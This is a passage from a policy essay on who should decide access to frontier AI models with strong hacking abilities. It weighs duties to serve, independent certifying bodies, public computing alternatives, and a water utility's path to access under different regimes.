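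The worry about investment is serious because these models cost so much to develop. But a duty to serve customers at a published price still lets the developer earn money from each customer, whereas a duty to hand the model to a competitor could destroy the developer's lead. The court's doubts about judges support having a regulator write the rules in advance, as Narechania and Sitaraman prefer. The slowness of lawsuits is another reason to do so. MCI sued in 1974 and was still in court nine years later, while an open-weight model took five months to catch up with Mythos 5 on hacking tests.

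### How can a developer serve everyone and still refuse dangerous users?

A duty to serve seems to conflict with the safety purpose of structured access. In *Deplatforming*, Sitaraman argues that American law has long managed this tension by letting companies with a duty to serve exclude people in limited and justifiable cases, a tradition he calls "reasonable deplatforming". The law then has to settle who may exclude a customer, from what, when, for which reasons and by what procedure.

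For a model like Mythos 5, the law could start with published safety conditions. An applicant might have to prove its identity, secure its machines, and test only systems it owns or has permission to test. The developer would have to refuse anyone who failed these conditions and serve anyone who met them. It could not refuse a company for competing with it or a researcher for criticising it.

Some attackers will appear to meet every condition for access. If the developer's staff had other reasons to suspect an applicant, they could temporarily refuse access and send their evidence to an outside reviewer, in confidence if necessary. The reviewer would have to confirm or lift the refusal within a fixed time, such as 14 days.

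Developers will also refuse doubtful cases if they can be punished for granting access but not for refusing it. Banks can face large fines for serving money launderers, so some have dropped whole groups of customers, such as small money-transfer firms, instead of checking each one. The law could protect a developer that followed the published conditions in good faith, even if a customer later misused the model, and fine a developer that kept refusing qualified applicants.

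A developer that set its own conditions for access could make them so strict that only its largest customers qualified. An outside authority should therefore review the conditions and approve only those that reduce risk. This test would allow a requirement for secure machines but rule out a minimum annual spend.

The duty could apply only to restricted abilities that applicants can't get elsewhere, and end when a comparable model becomes freely available. For the hacking ability of Mythos 5, the duty might have ended in November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These limits would keep regulators out of ordinary sales and partly address the Supreme Court's concern about investment. Because one developer's open release would end another's duty, the law would need a careful test of which models count as comparable.

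### Could an independent body decide?

Shevlane suggested in *Structured access* that one organisation could host models from many developers, as a "GitHub for structured access" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code). Its experts would decide which of a model's abilities each kind of user could use, apply the same standards to every model and check that users complied. The idea was partly to help university laboratories and small companies that cannot afford to run a controlled service themselves.

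The water utility would apply once instead of approaching every developer, and the people judging its application would have no product to sell. But the largest developers already have their own services and customers, so they would have little reason to hand their models to a central host unless the law required it.

A central host would also concentrate power. Thieves who broke into it could steal several leading models at once, and a government that wanted to cut off a critic would need to pressure only one organisation. Today an applicant that Anthropic refuses can still try OpenAI, but if a single body decided for every developer, a mistaken refusal would shut the applicant out of all their models.

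Much of this danger comes from having the same body host the models and decide who gets access. The body could instead certify applicants and hear appeals while the models stayed on the developers' own machines, and developers would have to accept anyone with a valid certificate. The body would then hold no weights for thieves to steal. It could still make mistakes or give in to pressure, so applicants would need a further appeal to a court. A second certifying body would give refused applicants another chance, but applicants might then all go to the more lenient one. To prevent this, both bodies would have to use the same published conditions, and an auditor would need to compare their decisions.

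The body's funding would affect its independence. If developers paid voluntarily, any of the few large ones could threaten to leave. High application fees would exclude small utilities, and a yearly government grant would let politicians punish decisions they disliked. A levy on developers' revenue, at a rate fixed by law, seems the least bad option because neither a developer nor an official could quickly withhold it. Congress, the president and perhaps the states could each appoint some of the board's members for fixed terms, so that none of them controlled it.

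Users could own the body. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that early American legislatures gave customers much of the voting power in the companies that ran turnpikes, canals and banks, which helped restrain monopoly prices. They suggest users could govern an AI model in a similar way. A cooperative of utilities might run a shared model well, but it would be bad at deciding who is dangerous, because its members would want easy access for themselves and the public would bear much of the harm if one of them let an attacker in. Members might also vote to keep out newcomers.

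### Public alternatives

Refusals would do less harm if applicants had somewhere else to go. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects to a few companies deciding who can work with the strongest AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 were wrong because "they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He proposes a research commons that brings together scientists from many institutions and gives them the means to work at the frontier. It would need public and philanthropic money, a very large supply of chips, leading researchers, and access to state-of-the-art models.

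The last item is a weakness because, if the commons depended on closed models, their developers could still refuse it access. The commons could train its own models, but Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model at billions of dollars and accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Konwinski hopes scarcity would push researchers towards methods the companies have overlooked. That could well lead to good science, but researchers couldn't rely on it to produce a replacement for Mythos 5.

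Public computing programmes are still small by the industry's standards. Britain's Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer for AI research, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's xAI had around 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre that year. In 2023, a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power and data, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024.

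Narechania and Sitaraman favour a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones and so pushes them to lower prices and improve quality. They warn that the American programme could end up buying computing time from the same few cloud companies. That would help researchers pay for computing, but it would also strengthen the companies the programme was meant to offer an alternative to.

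Running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one, so public programmes could be more useful hosting models than developing them. From November 2026, a public computing centre could in principle have offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to water utilities and hospitals that could not run it themselves. The centre would still have to turn some applicants away, and would need to publish its conditions for access to do so fairly. But unlike a private developer, a public body usually has to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court. The service would stay a few months behind the best closed models and would depend on companies like Moonshot continuing to publish their models' weights.

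### Three ways to refuse a water utility

Imagine the utility supplies 300,000 people. Software controls its pumps and the chemicals it adds to the water. Some of that software came from an outside supplier, and the utility wants to find any flaws before an attacker does.

Under developer discretion, as in April 2026, the utility asks Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic refuses and does not have to explain why. The utility can ask OpenAI, hire a security firm that already has access, or urge its software supplier to try to join Glasswing. It can also wait. Anthropic began adding water organisations in June, and an open-weight model with comparable skills arrived in November. Each of these options depends on another organisation's goodwill or on no attack happening in the meantime.

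If the government's list is unpublished, the utility may not learn who refused it. The developer might blame the government, and officials might reply that companies choose their own partners. The utility can ask the Department of Homeland Security for help under the executive order, but it has no right it could enforce in court. It can also write to its members of Congress or request the criteria under the Freedom of Information Act, although Protect Democracy's similar request produced mostly blacked-out pages. Trying another developer may not help either, because officials who object to the utility could keep it from using any covered model, leaving it with older models and open-weight ones.

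If the criteria are published and refusals can be appealed, the utility can check whether it qualifies before it applies. Suppose the rules require a decision within 20 days, and the developer refuses on the last day because two of the utility's contractors have not had security checks and because it believes the utility has no permission to test its supplier's software. The utility sends the contractors for checks. It appeals the second reason, which is mistaken, and attaches the contract that gives it permission. The reviewer has 14 days to decide and rules in the utility's favour. Once the contractors pass their checks, the developer must supply the model at the published price. The process might take two months.

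If the reviewer missed the deadline, the rules could send the case straight to a higher reviewer and let the utility use a version of the model with stronger safeguards while it waits. Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer would automatically get permission to release a model after a missed deadline. The utility should not automatically get the model it requested, because an unchecked applicant could be an attacker.

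If the utility's network were so insecure that an intruder could take over its account, the developer would be right to refuse access and the reviewer should uphold the refusal. The utility would at least learn what to repair, and in the meantime a security firm with access could search for flaws on its behalf. Many small utilities have nobody to fill in the forms, let alone install the fixes, so a state agency could apply on behalf of dozens of them together, run the model on their software and send engineers to help with the repairs.
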